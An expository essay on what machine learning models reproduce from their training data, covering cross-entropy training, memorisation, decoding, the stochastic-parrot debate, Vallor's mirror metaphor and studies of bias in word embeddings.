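# How to characterise what machine learning systems reproduce from their training data

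## What a trained model contains and what it gives back

Machine learning systems such as chatbots and image generators get their abilities from examples. Developers collect a large body of text, images or other records, called the training data, and a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit those records. The trained model can then produce text or images. Researchers, judges and the public disagree about what passes from the data into the model and from the model into its outputs. They tend to answer with comparisons, describing a trained model as a parrot, a mirror, a compressed copy, a library, a simulator, or a learner of the rules underlying the data.

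Most of these are metaphors, which describe an unfamiliar thing in terms of a familiar one and can hide the differences between them. Calling a model a library conveys that it holds what people have written and that a reader can consult it, but hides the fact that a model doesn't store each book separately. Judging any of these comparisons requires a rough understanding of how people build and use the models. Language models are the easiest place to start because the arithmetic behind them is simple.

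### Fitting a model to text

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program splits text into tokens and assigns a number to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020), a model given "The food was" could assign high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

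A model computes the probabilities from the input by multiplying and adding with numbers called weights, or parameters. Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage, comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program takes a stretch of existing text, computes the model's prediction for each token from the tokens before it, compares the prediction with the actual token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It then repeats the process with more text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

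"Better" has an exact meaning here. Training tries to make one number, the cross-entropy loss, as small as it can:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_i\mid c_i)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ for the number of predictions the model makes over the training data, $c_i$ for the context (the tokens before the $i$-th prediction), and $w_i$ for the token that comes next in the text. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the results over the data. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability 1 contributes 0 bits, one at 1/2 contributes 1 bit, and one at 1/100 contributes about 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot.

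Suppose the training data contain 100 sentences that begin "the nurse said that", of which 70 continue with "she" and 30 with "he". Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "she", which leaves $1-q$ for "he". The average loss over the 100 sentences is

$$L(q) = -0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$$

| Probability for "she" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 |
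| 0.99 | 2.00 |

The curve is flat only at $q = 0.7$, where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, so an ideal fit copies the proportions of the data. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "she" predicts the right word in 70 sentences but still has a higher loss than a coin toss, because its loss on the other 30 is so large. The lowest possible loss is 0.88 bits, which is the uncertainty in the sentences themselves. Any loss above that is the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the data.

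The same holds for any context. A model that could represent any function of its input would reach the lowest possible loss by counting alone (Izzo, 2026, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*). The probability of a next token would be the number of times the context occurs followed by that token, divided by the number of times the context occurs at all.

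In this result, "the data" means the text the developers used for training, which differs from both the web and the world. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, chose how much to draw from each kind of source, and repeated text they rated as higher quality. A 70 to 30 split in such a mixture may not match the split on the web, let alone the one in hospitals.

Nearly every long context occurs only once in the training data. Izzo estimates that in a random sample from the training text of the models he studied, at most about 1% of the examples would be short enough to be exceptions. When a context occurs once, counting gives probability 1 to the continuation in the data, so a model that fit the data perfectly would reproduce that text word for word. Saunshi and colleagues state a related theorem in which the loss has its only minimum at the true probabilities of the next word. If a training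 corpus is a sample from some wider process of writing, the counted and true probabilities nearly agree for a context that occurs ten thousand times, but they can differ greatly for one that occurs once. This difference underlies the distinction between memorisation and generalisation. Memorisation is the encoding of specific training items in the weights, in a form from which someone could reconstruct them. Generalisation is what a model has learned about the process that produced the data, as opposed to particular items in it.

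Real models do some of both. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia, a set of research models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with counts from their training text, using a sample that deliberately mixed common and rare strings, short and long. For a fifth of the strings, the match was almost perfect. Most of the best matches were templates and stock computer code with one fixed continuation. The worst matches included strings such as "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs once in the data. The largest model gave almost no probability to the word that follows it there and instead spread the probability over many plausible words, which is roughly what one would want from a model that had learned about English in general.

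Izzo's odder finding is about strings that occur more than ten thousand times and have many different continuations. The counts for these strings are reliable, but the more evenly the continuations were spread, the worse the model matched them, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model. The exact figures may not carry over to other models, because Pythia is small by current standards and its two largest models started training from wrongly specified settings. Still, training seems to reach the ideal of copying the proportions in some places and miss it in others. Saunshi and colleagues had already warned that no one can expect to reach this ideal in practice, because the training procedure, the data and what a model can express are all limited.

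In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a similar nurse sentence on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, with the rest spread over other possible continuations. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. These figures show that GPT-2 associates "nurse" with "she", but without a count of such sentences in its training data, we can't tell whether the association is stronger or weaker in the model than in the data.

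### From probabilities to a chatbot's answer

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used three methods in turn: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on examples keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the text. The argument about proportions therefore still applies, but to the proportions in the examples. It does not carry over to the other two methods, because rewarding correct or well-liked answers does not specifically train the model to say "she" seven times in ten.

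Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 45 billion tokens of post-training for Olmo 3 against 5.93 trillion of pretraining, less than 1%. Post-training took a larger share of the time, about 9 of the 56 days spent on the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, partly because the developers ran each step several times to find good settings. The two stages also overlap in the kind of text they use. Between them, Ettinger and colleagues ran a middle stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model had already been trained on text in the manner of an assistant.

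The weights then stay fixed, and ordinary use begins. The probabilities that a model gives to every possible continuation make up its learned distribution. Decoding is the procedure that turns this distribution into one actual output. Say a model gives "delicious" 0.5, "expensive" 0.3 and "bland" 0.2 after "The food was". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the food is delicious every time. Plain sampling draws at random in the stated proportions. Temperature sampling first reshapes them, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1:

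$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the three words get about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which favours the most likely word; at $T = 2$ they get 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Nucleus sampling (also called top-p) keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, "bland" can never appear. Whichever method a developer picks, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The choice of method affects any claim about proportions, since greedy decoding would produce "she" every time even if the model had faithfully learned a 70 to 30 split.

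Many image generators are diffusion models, which follow the same plan but are trained to estimate noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise is left (*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, 2025), and a network learns to estimate the noise in the noisy picture. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, the average squared difference between the added noise $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average and $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps of noise. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The target is again the distribution of the training data, and each generated image is one draw from it.

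### Which thing is under discussion

A sentence such as "the model copied its training data" can refer to several different things. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) separates them with four distinctions, which he uses to diagnose the six misconceptions.

Lin begins by distinguishing the training objective from the deployed system. Developers fit the weights by next-token prediction, but people use a product built around the model, with instructions, search, tools and filters. The product can do things that the model alone cannot, so a limit of the objective need not be a limit of the system. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also reports that in the official app of the Chinese model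 DeepSeek-R1, political censorship is partly in the weights and partly in separate filters on the company's servers, so the app's refusals alone do not reveal what the weights contain. Lin groups post-training with the weights because it changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and cannot simply be removed.

Lin also distinguishes the learned distribution from a single sample. One bland answer, sampled under particular settings, is weak evidence that the model contains nothing else. One striking answer picked from a thousand is also weak evidence of what the model usually produces.

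Lin's distinction about memory matters most for disputes over copying. Information can be stored in the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. It can also be in the context, meaning the conversation and any documents the product has given the model, or in outside storage such as logs, user profiles and searchable databases. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article word for word, the article may have come from its weights, or a search tool may have fetched it. The user sees the same text either way, but only text reproduced from the weights is evidence about what the model stored during training.

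Lin's remaining distinction is between competence and agency. A system may perform a task reliably without having beliefs, desires or intentions, and fluent first-person prose is poor evidence for any of these. Lin holds that current models lack human-like understanding, which is contested, but the distinction does not depend on that view. Researchers can measure whether a model solves a problem without settling what, if anything, it experiences.

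### Four senses of "reproduce"

Even with the object settled, "reproduce" is ambiguous. A model might give back:

- exact wording, as when it continues a famous speech verbatim;
- proportions, as when "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 70 of 100 samples because it did so in the data;
- style and character, as when it writes a new complaint in the voice of a tired ward nurse, with no sentence taken from anyone;
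- underlying rules, as when it puts a clause with a subject and a verb after "said that", or adds two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in the training text.

A model can easily reproduce the style of its training data without the exact words, or the grammar without the proportions. For example, a model that imitates a novelist flawlessly may contain none of her sentences, and one that writes "she" every time has kept the grammar but lost the proportions of the pronouns. Training can produce any of these kinds of learning, because each can lower the loss. Memorising exact words helps with a passage that the data repeat thousands of times, and matching proportions helps where the same opening leads to different endings. Picking up the writer's style helps far into a long document, and being able to add helps with a table of sums.

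The rival descriptions often concern different items on this list. People who call a model a library or a compressed copy mostly have its reproduction of wording in mind, exact or approximate. Those who call it a mirror are talking about proportions, and those who call it a simulator are talking about style and character. The same model can therefore be both a mirror and a compressed copy. The parrot and the learner of rules are harder to reconcile, because people who use these descriptions disagree about the same item, namely whether the weights contain anything beyond the surface patterns of text.

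## The stochastic parrot: recombined language without meaning

The idea of the stochastic parrot rests on a distinction between the form of language and its meaning. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set it out in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using NLU for natural language understanding. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. A speaker has a communicative intent, for instance to get somebody to open a window, and chooses words to convey it. A listener understands the speaker by working back from the words to the intent. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from form alone can't learn this relation, however much text it gets.

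### The octopus

Their argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent but has never seen the islands and at first knows no English. It is good at spotting statistical patterns, so in time it learns which words appear in similar contexts and how B tends to reply to A. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

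At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and O has seen many replies to small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may still get by with a reply like "great idea", because similar messages drew such replies before, and A will assume that B means it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To give a useful answer, O would need to know what bears and sticks are like, but it has only seen the words used in messages.

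The bear episode has turned out to be a poor prediction. A current chatbot will give A sensible advice because its training data include much writing about bears and sticks, while O had only the islanders' messages. A defender could replace the bear with an emergency nobody has ever written about, but the argument would then depend on how well future models perform. The episode works better as a point about reference. Suppose a coconut and a rope both sank to the seabed. O might by then be able to discuss coconuts at length, but nothing in the islanders' messages would have shown it which of the two objects was the coconut.

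Bender and Koller make the same point about computer code. They argue that a system trained on a vast number of Java programs, but never on their execution or output, cannot learn what a program does. Real collections of code, however, contain tests and comments that state the expected output. The claim also applies only to training on form alone. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that link words to other things, such as pictures, and many current models do train on pictures as well as text.

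### The parrot paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where they made the distinction between form and meaning one part of a wider case against building ever larger language models. The biggest model on their list had 1.57 trillion weights and 745 gigabytes of training text, compared with 340 million weights and 16 gigabytes for BERT, a Google model from two years earlier. Some of their objections are environmental. They cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person.

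Bender and colleagues also object that nobody knows what is in such large collections. Developers build up what the paper calls documentation debt, meaning that they have no record of the contents and the collection is too big to document afterwards. The selection is also skewed. GPT-2's text came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, and OpenAI then filtered the web text for its successor, GPT-3, by selecting pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. The developers of another collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words", which removed pornography but would also have reduced the amount of text from sites run by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

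"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned of wasted research. Models such as BERT had topped tests of language understanding, but other researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions and found that the models had been relying on them. On this view, a field that keeps pursuing higher scores on such tests may learn little about how to build a system that understands.

Bender and colleagues introduce the parrot metaphor while discussing how readers interpret text. Readers automatically form a rough picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions and interpret the words in that light, even when the writer is a stranger or long dead. One of the paper's examples is GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The answer reads like an encyclopedia entry, with dates and military postings, and a reader naturally takes it as somebody's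 account of a man's life. Bender and colleagues hold that no one is giving an account of anything. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

The harm comes when readers trust machine-generated text as they would trust a person. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The man had at least meant something by his post, but when a language model writes text from scratch, there may be no one accountable for whether it is true.

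### The argument in steps

Put together, the two papers give an argument of roughly this shape:

1. A language pairs forms with meanings.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. A learner that gets only forms cannot learn the meanings that go with them.
4. So a language model means nothing by its output and refers to nothing with it.
5. Readers attribute meaning and intent to any fluent text in a language they know.
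6. So the coherence that readers find in a model's output is their own contribution, and doesn't show that the model understands.

The observation about readers is the least disputed of these, and it would hold even if models did understand. It limits what anyone can conclude from being impressed by a conversation. It applies less to results that don't depend on a reader's interpretation, such as whether a program written by a model runs correctly. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the step from "only forms" to "no meanings", which the octopus example is meant to support.

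The argument up to step 4 supports the modest claim that a language model has no communicative intent and its words don't refer to the world. The strong parrot claim adds that the surface statistics of the training text, such as how often one word follows another or appears near it, fully explain the model's behaviour. The octopus argument doesn't establish the strong claim, because O is brilliant by stipulation and may have worked out English grammar, the rules of arithmetic and a good deal of logic from the cable traffic without knowing what a coconut is.

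"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) does not separate the claim that language models recombine text from the claim that their output lacks meaning. Its phrase "haphazardly stitching together" describes a mechanism, and a rather crude one. The paper also denies that generated text rests on "any model of the world". This goes beyond denying intent, since a system could keep track of where things are in a story without intending to communicate. Yet the paper grants that there are interesting questions about what BERT and GPT-3 learn of linguistic structure, which suggests that the answer is not obviously "nothing".

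### What Bender has said since

Bender returned to the phrase in an October 2024 interview, which she, Costello and colleagues published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025). She now prefers to base the metaphor on the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, rather than on the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. She also answers the common objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before by explaining that "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase never implied word-for-word repetition.

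Bender describes the 2021 paper's discussion of generated text as speculative when it was written, because most language models were then components of other systems. In speech recognition, for example, the model ranked possible transcripts by how much they resembled its training text, and the content came from the person speaking. Bender and her co-authors doubted that people would have much use for text with no speaker behind it, and she says they did not foresee the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT. She adds that they also missed the taking of other people's work for training data and the exploitation of the workers who label it.

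Bender has not changed her position on the central point. She says that language models have "only the form side of language", and that when a likely next word happens to be true, that is by chance. Read literally, "by chance" is too strong. The most likely word after "the capital of France is" is the true one, because people who write about France mostly get its capital right. But Bender can defend the claim that the procedure is the same whether the result is true or false.

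In the same interview she grants that the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words reflect grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and also some word meaning, so that "dog" and "cat" come out as similar. She attributes all of this to the way words are distributed in text. That fits the modest claim well, but it counts against the strong claim, because it makes "haphazardly" hard to take at face value.

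*The AI Con*, Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, shifts the criticism from models to the companies that sell them. In the interview, Bender says the title is a metaphor for how these companies make money, by claiming that their systems already solve all sorts of problems or soon will. Her *Media* page lists an Italian op-ed that she and Hanna published in March 2026, whose title translates as "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

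### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a related view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that "hallucinations", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, is wrong, and instead use "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech without regard to truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. They call bullshit soft when the speaker doesn't intend to mislead anyone about his aims, and hard when he does. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to write convincing text and not to convey how things are.

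The charge of bullshit is different from Bender's. A car dealer who says that a car has had one careful owner, without knowing or caring whether it has, says something meaningful that may even be true. His fault is his indifference to the facts, while the octopus lacks any connection between the words and the facts. Someone could therefore accept that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful and still call them bullshit.

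Bender prefers "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that a model perceives things, but she thinks "bullshit" still treats the model too much like a person. ChatGPT can't "not care", she says, because there is nothing there that could care. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) reports a similar objection, that even a bullshitter has some intent, such as steering a conversation. The soft version of the charge partly avoids this objection because it requires only indifference, not a plan to deceive. It matters little whether something with no attitudes can be called indifferent, since that is a question about the word.

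Training matters more. Kempt and Lavie point to reinforcement learning that rewards a model for verifiably correct answers in mathematics or coding. A developer who trains a model this way is no longer indifferent to truth, at least on problems with checkable answers. This weakens the bullshit charge where it rests on what the system was designed for. It does little to weaken Bender's charge, because a model can be rewarded for the right number without learning what the number refers to.

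### Whether text alone can give meaning

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), the fullest survey of the philosophical replies, Anders Søgaard identifies a gap in the argument from form. Training a model on a task about word forms doesn't imply that it learns only word forms. That conclusion also requires the premise that syntax, the patterns in which forms occur, can never be enough for semantics. Søgaard treats this premise as an empirical claim that might be false.

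His own case against it begins with the point that a model has far too little room to memorise its training text, so it has to guess most missing words. Guessing well, he says, requires semantics. That last step needs more support, because older models that only counted short runs of words also guessed words in sentences they had never seen, and few people would credit them with semantics. The argument therefore depends on how good the guesses are, and on what sort of question.

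Part of the disagreement is about what counts as meaning. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of language. For example, anyone who knows what "car" means can infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and things. Søgaard lists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) among those who hold that language models have inferential but not referential semantics, and he quotes their remark that many meaningful terms have "no discernible referent at all". "Nevertheless" is a fair example. If its meaning consists in how it connects statements, a model can learn that meaning from text alone.

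Bender can reply that relations among words are still relations among forms, on the definition she and Koller use. An old comparison in this debate is with a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. She could discover which words stand in for which others without ever learning that any of them is about horses. Søgaard suspects that the two camps largely agree on the facts, and that those who say "all syntax" would, if pressed, accept inferential semantics under another name. Bender's remark about "dog" and "cat" supports his view. But her reply works much better for "horse" than for "nevertheless", so the claim that a model's output is without any reference to meaning needs a narrower wording than the 2021 paper gave it.

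Søgaard also thinks that a model can acquire a limited form of reference from text. A model represents words as points in a space, where distances reflect how the words are related. Researchers have found that the arrangements for different languages are similar enough to extract a bilingual dictionary by matching them, without any example translations. Words and pictures can also be matched this way, to a degree. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or relations between pieces of text. He calls the result weak referential semantics, because it links words to some other representation of the world and not to the world itself.

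In the thought experiment, an octopus that climbed ashore might need only a few glances to match its map of English to the island. This counts against the argument, since it means that text contains much of the information needed for reference. Bender can still answer that the octopus has to climb ashore. In the studies, researchers supply the pictures and compute the match, and a model that never gets pictures has nothing to connect its map to the world. Some philosophers have also long objected that structural resemblance is easy to find, because with enough freedom one can map almost anything onto anything. Søgaard replies that the distances between words are fixed before anyone looks for a match, which removes most of that freedom.

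A model's words might instead get their reference from the people who wrote its training data. In the account of names that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, a person can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Someone once gave him the name, others learned it from them, and it was passed on to today's speakers. Søgaard cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023), among others, for extending this idea to language models. A model gets "Aristotle" from writers who used it to refer to Aristotle, so perhaps the model's word refers to him too. On this view, the octopus was already connected to coconuts through A and B.

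Søgaard's main worry is that such a test is too easy to pass. A model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would belong to the same causal chain as the best model. He also imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. If this was the only such sentence in the training data, the causal account gives no reason to say that the first model understands it better. Søgaard settles on a mixed view, in which colour words, for example, get their reference mainly from a model's internal map and proper names get theirs mainly from the causal chain.

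Bender can also reply using Kripke's own account, which requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as the people she got it from did. If models have no intentions, they can't meet this condition, and the causal chain doesn't extend to their use of the name. A defender of the causal view can fall back on the weaker claim that the words in the output have their ordinary English meanings. In the same way, "I have lost my passport" has its ordinary meaning in a phrase book, whoever prints it, even though nobody is using it there to report a lost passport. This weaker claim seems right, but it doesn't challenge Bender's conclusion about the model.

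Some philosophers, including Patrick Butlin (2021), hold that chatbots can refer although the underlying models can't, because people corrected the chatbots during post-training. Søgaard objects that if a base model were so good that post-training changed none of its weights, this view would imply that the files from before and after training were identical but only the second understood English, and the same would be true of their copies. That may be less absurd than he thinks, since a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in its history, and the difference matters. But then no test of a model's abilities could detect understanding, and most people who ask whether a chatbot understands them want to know what it can do.

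### Reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have sold "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kempt and Lavie think the parrot comparison suited earlier models but doesn't fit these. A reasoning model can try one approach, find an error in what it has written, and go back. Unlike a parrot, it thus gains information from its own output. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that models of the current design can solve a wider class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer at once. They also warn that people who picture a parrot will underestimate these systems and see less reason to regulate them.

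They concede a lot to Bender. They say reasoning models lack understanding, common sense and any grounding in experience, which makes the models' reasoning brittle. But they argue that reasoning can be a kind of behaviour, which a system can learn by imitating people who reason well, and that it doesn't require understanding. This doesn't affect the modest claim, which is not about how many problems a model can solve. Their complaint that the metaphor treats machine language as worse than human language, and not merely different in kind, applies more to the phrase as people use it than to the 2021 definition.

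Bender could also say that the written steps are more text of the same sort, and that readers supply the reasoning in them as they supply the meaning elsewhere. Kempt and Lavie mention a finding that lends this some support. In some tasks, models did as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced the written steps, but failed when they had neither. So the sentences that look like reasoning were not what solved the problem. But the finding also counts against the strong parrot claim, because a model that does as well with meaningless tokens isn't reaching its answer by stitching together familiar phrases about the problem. The extra tokens give it room for more computation, though what it computes remains an open question.

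### What only the strong claim predicts

The modest claim implies very little about how well a model performs. A model could pass every exam and still have no communicative intent, so test scores can neither refute nor confirm the claim. Arguments from a model's failures, such as the 2021 paper's point about clues in test questions, are therefore evidence only about the strong claim.

The strong claim makes predictions only if "surface statistics" has a narrow meaning. If the term covers every regularity that can be extracted from text, including the rules of arithmetic, the claim rules nothing out. In the narrow sense, a model's success should depend on how familiar the wording is. It should solve a well-known puzzle in its usual wording but fail when the wording is unusual, and it should give the usual answer even when a small change to the puzzle has made that answer wrong. The claim also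 implies that if a model reads a story in which a key moves from a drawer to a coat pocket, its internal numbers should reflect which words have appeared near "key", but not where the key now is. If researchers found a record of the key's location in those numbers, and could change the model's answer by altering it, the strong claim would be false. The modest claim could still be true, because the model could keep track of the key without meaning anything by the word.

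## The mirror: a reflection of past human behaviour

Like Bender, the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that chatbots understand nothing, but her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) is mainly about what their output carries over from the people who supplied the data. She compares a trained model to a mirror, but only if it learns from records of human speech, writing, pictures and decisions. In an interview about the book, Nonprofit Quarterly's *The AI Mirror* (2024), she excludes AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because it could only be a mirror of proteins.

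### Surface, light and image

Vallor details the comparison in her *Inaugural Lecture* at the University of Edinburgh. The surface of the mirror is the learning algorithm and the model it produces, the light is data, and the image is the output. Ordinary glass stays the same whatever it reflects, so she asks her audience to imagine glass that reflects better the more light falls on it. The training data are the light that polishes this glass. After training, a user's prompt is new light, and the answer is the reflected image.

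A model's answer mostly reflects people other than the user, many of whom wrote years ago, whereas a mirror shows whoever is standing in front of it. If someone asks a chatbot for a wedding speech, it arranges a few details about the couple much as thousands of earlier speakers arranged theirs. Vallor accounts for this by calling the answers composite reflections of the data.

Vallor writes that a system that reflects human thought is not a second mind, just as the body in a bathroom mirror is not a second body. In the lecture she adds that a reflected flame does not burn. But a reflected flame does light up a room, so some properties survive reflection, and the comparison can't settle whether thinking is one of them. Her main argument is that minds depend on living bodies, including the hormones and the digestive system as well as the brain. She points out that a single model could steer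 a thousand robots at once, whereas a person is her body and doesn't steer it. Anyone who believes that the right computation is enough for a mind will reject this argument, and the mirror comparison gives them no further reason to change their view.

Vallor fears that people will mistake the reflection for a mind, or start to understand themselves through it. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, is less worried that people will mistake it for a mind. He notes that photographs of fairies fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, but that people have since learned what a photograph can prove.

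### Old patterns in new decisions

Vallor told New Humanist that an AI mirror can reflect only the past, because all its data comes from there. For example, a hiring program may learn from records of whom a company hired and promoted. Its developers measure success by how well it predicts those records, so a program that learns the recruiters' prejudices will score better than one that doesn't. When the company uses the predictions to choose new staff, it applies the old pattern to people who were never in the data.

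Vallor's example is a hiring program that Amazon built because it suspected its recruiters of bias, and later scrapped. The program wasn't given applicants' gender, but it marked down a CV that said the applicant had been president of a women's chess club. Governments have had similar trouble with models used to detect benefit fraud, which had learned from officials' earlier suspicion of single parents, disabled people and immigrants. She says that a failure of this sort brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

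A mirror also reflects only the light that reaches it. According to Vallor, the data heavily overrepresent men, English speakers, the Global North and people wealthy enough to get online early. Many books and works of art never became data because nobody valued their makers enough to digitise the works or discuss them on Reddit. Activities that people seldom write down, such as how an experienced nurse calms a frightened patient, must be missing too. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in their review of *The AI Mirror*, explain that this worries Vallor because a model's output can pass for an objective view of humanity even though it reflects the experience of a limited group.

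### Social patterns in word statistics

The best evidence for the mirror comes from word embeddings, a simpler technology than chatbots. A program uses a large collection of text to compute a vector, or list of a few hundred numbers, for every word. Bender grants that vectors of this kind are similar for "dog" and "cat".

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for human associations in these vectors. Psychologists measure such associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they pair concepts. Most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is higher the more similar the vectors are. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of pleasant words and a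 set $B$ of unpleasant ones, they computed

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive if the word lies closer to the pleasant set. They then compared two groups of words, such as flowers $X$ and insects $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

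The effect size $d$ is the gap between the two group averages, divided by the spread of all the scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. To keep the experimenters' choices from affecting the result, the study used ready-made vectors that other researchers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

| Association | $d$ in people | $d$ in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
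| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Every association tested appeared in the vectors. A further test used names from a field experiment in which employers had offered 50% more interviews to applicants with European American names than to applicants with identical CVs and African American names. In the vectors, the European American names were closer to the pleasant words than the African American names were.

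The two columns of numbers aren't comparable because one describes people and the other describes words, so the 1.81 does not mean that the web is more sexist than its readers. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the word test systematically overestimates bias, which makes the sizes of its results doubtful. Their direction is harder to dismiss, because it matched the human result every time and a second set of vectors from other text gave much the same results.

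Caliskan and colleagues then compared the vectors with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. So the same arithmetic recovers a harmless preference for flowers, a racial prejudice and a fact about the labour market. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP post about the draft paper, Narayanan warns that algorithms have no good way of telling these apart.

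In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tracked how the gender associations of occupations changed over time. They used nine sets of word vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, built from historical American books and other texts. In each set, they measured whether occupation names lay closer to words for women or words for men. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean towards men shrank as women's share of these jobs rose. In a separate set of vectors from Google News, women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its lean ($r^2 = 0.499$).

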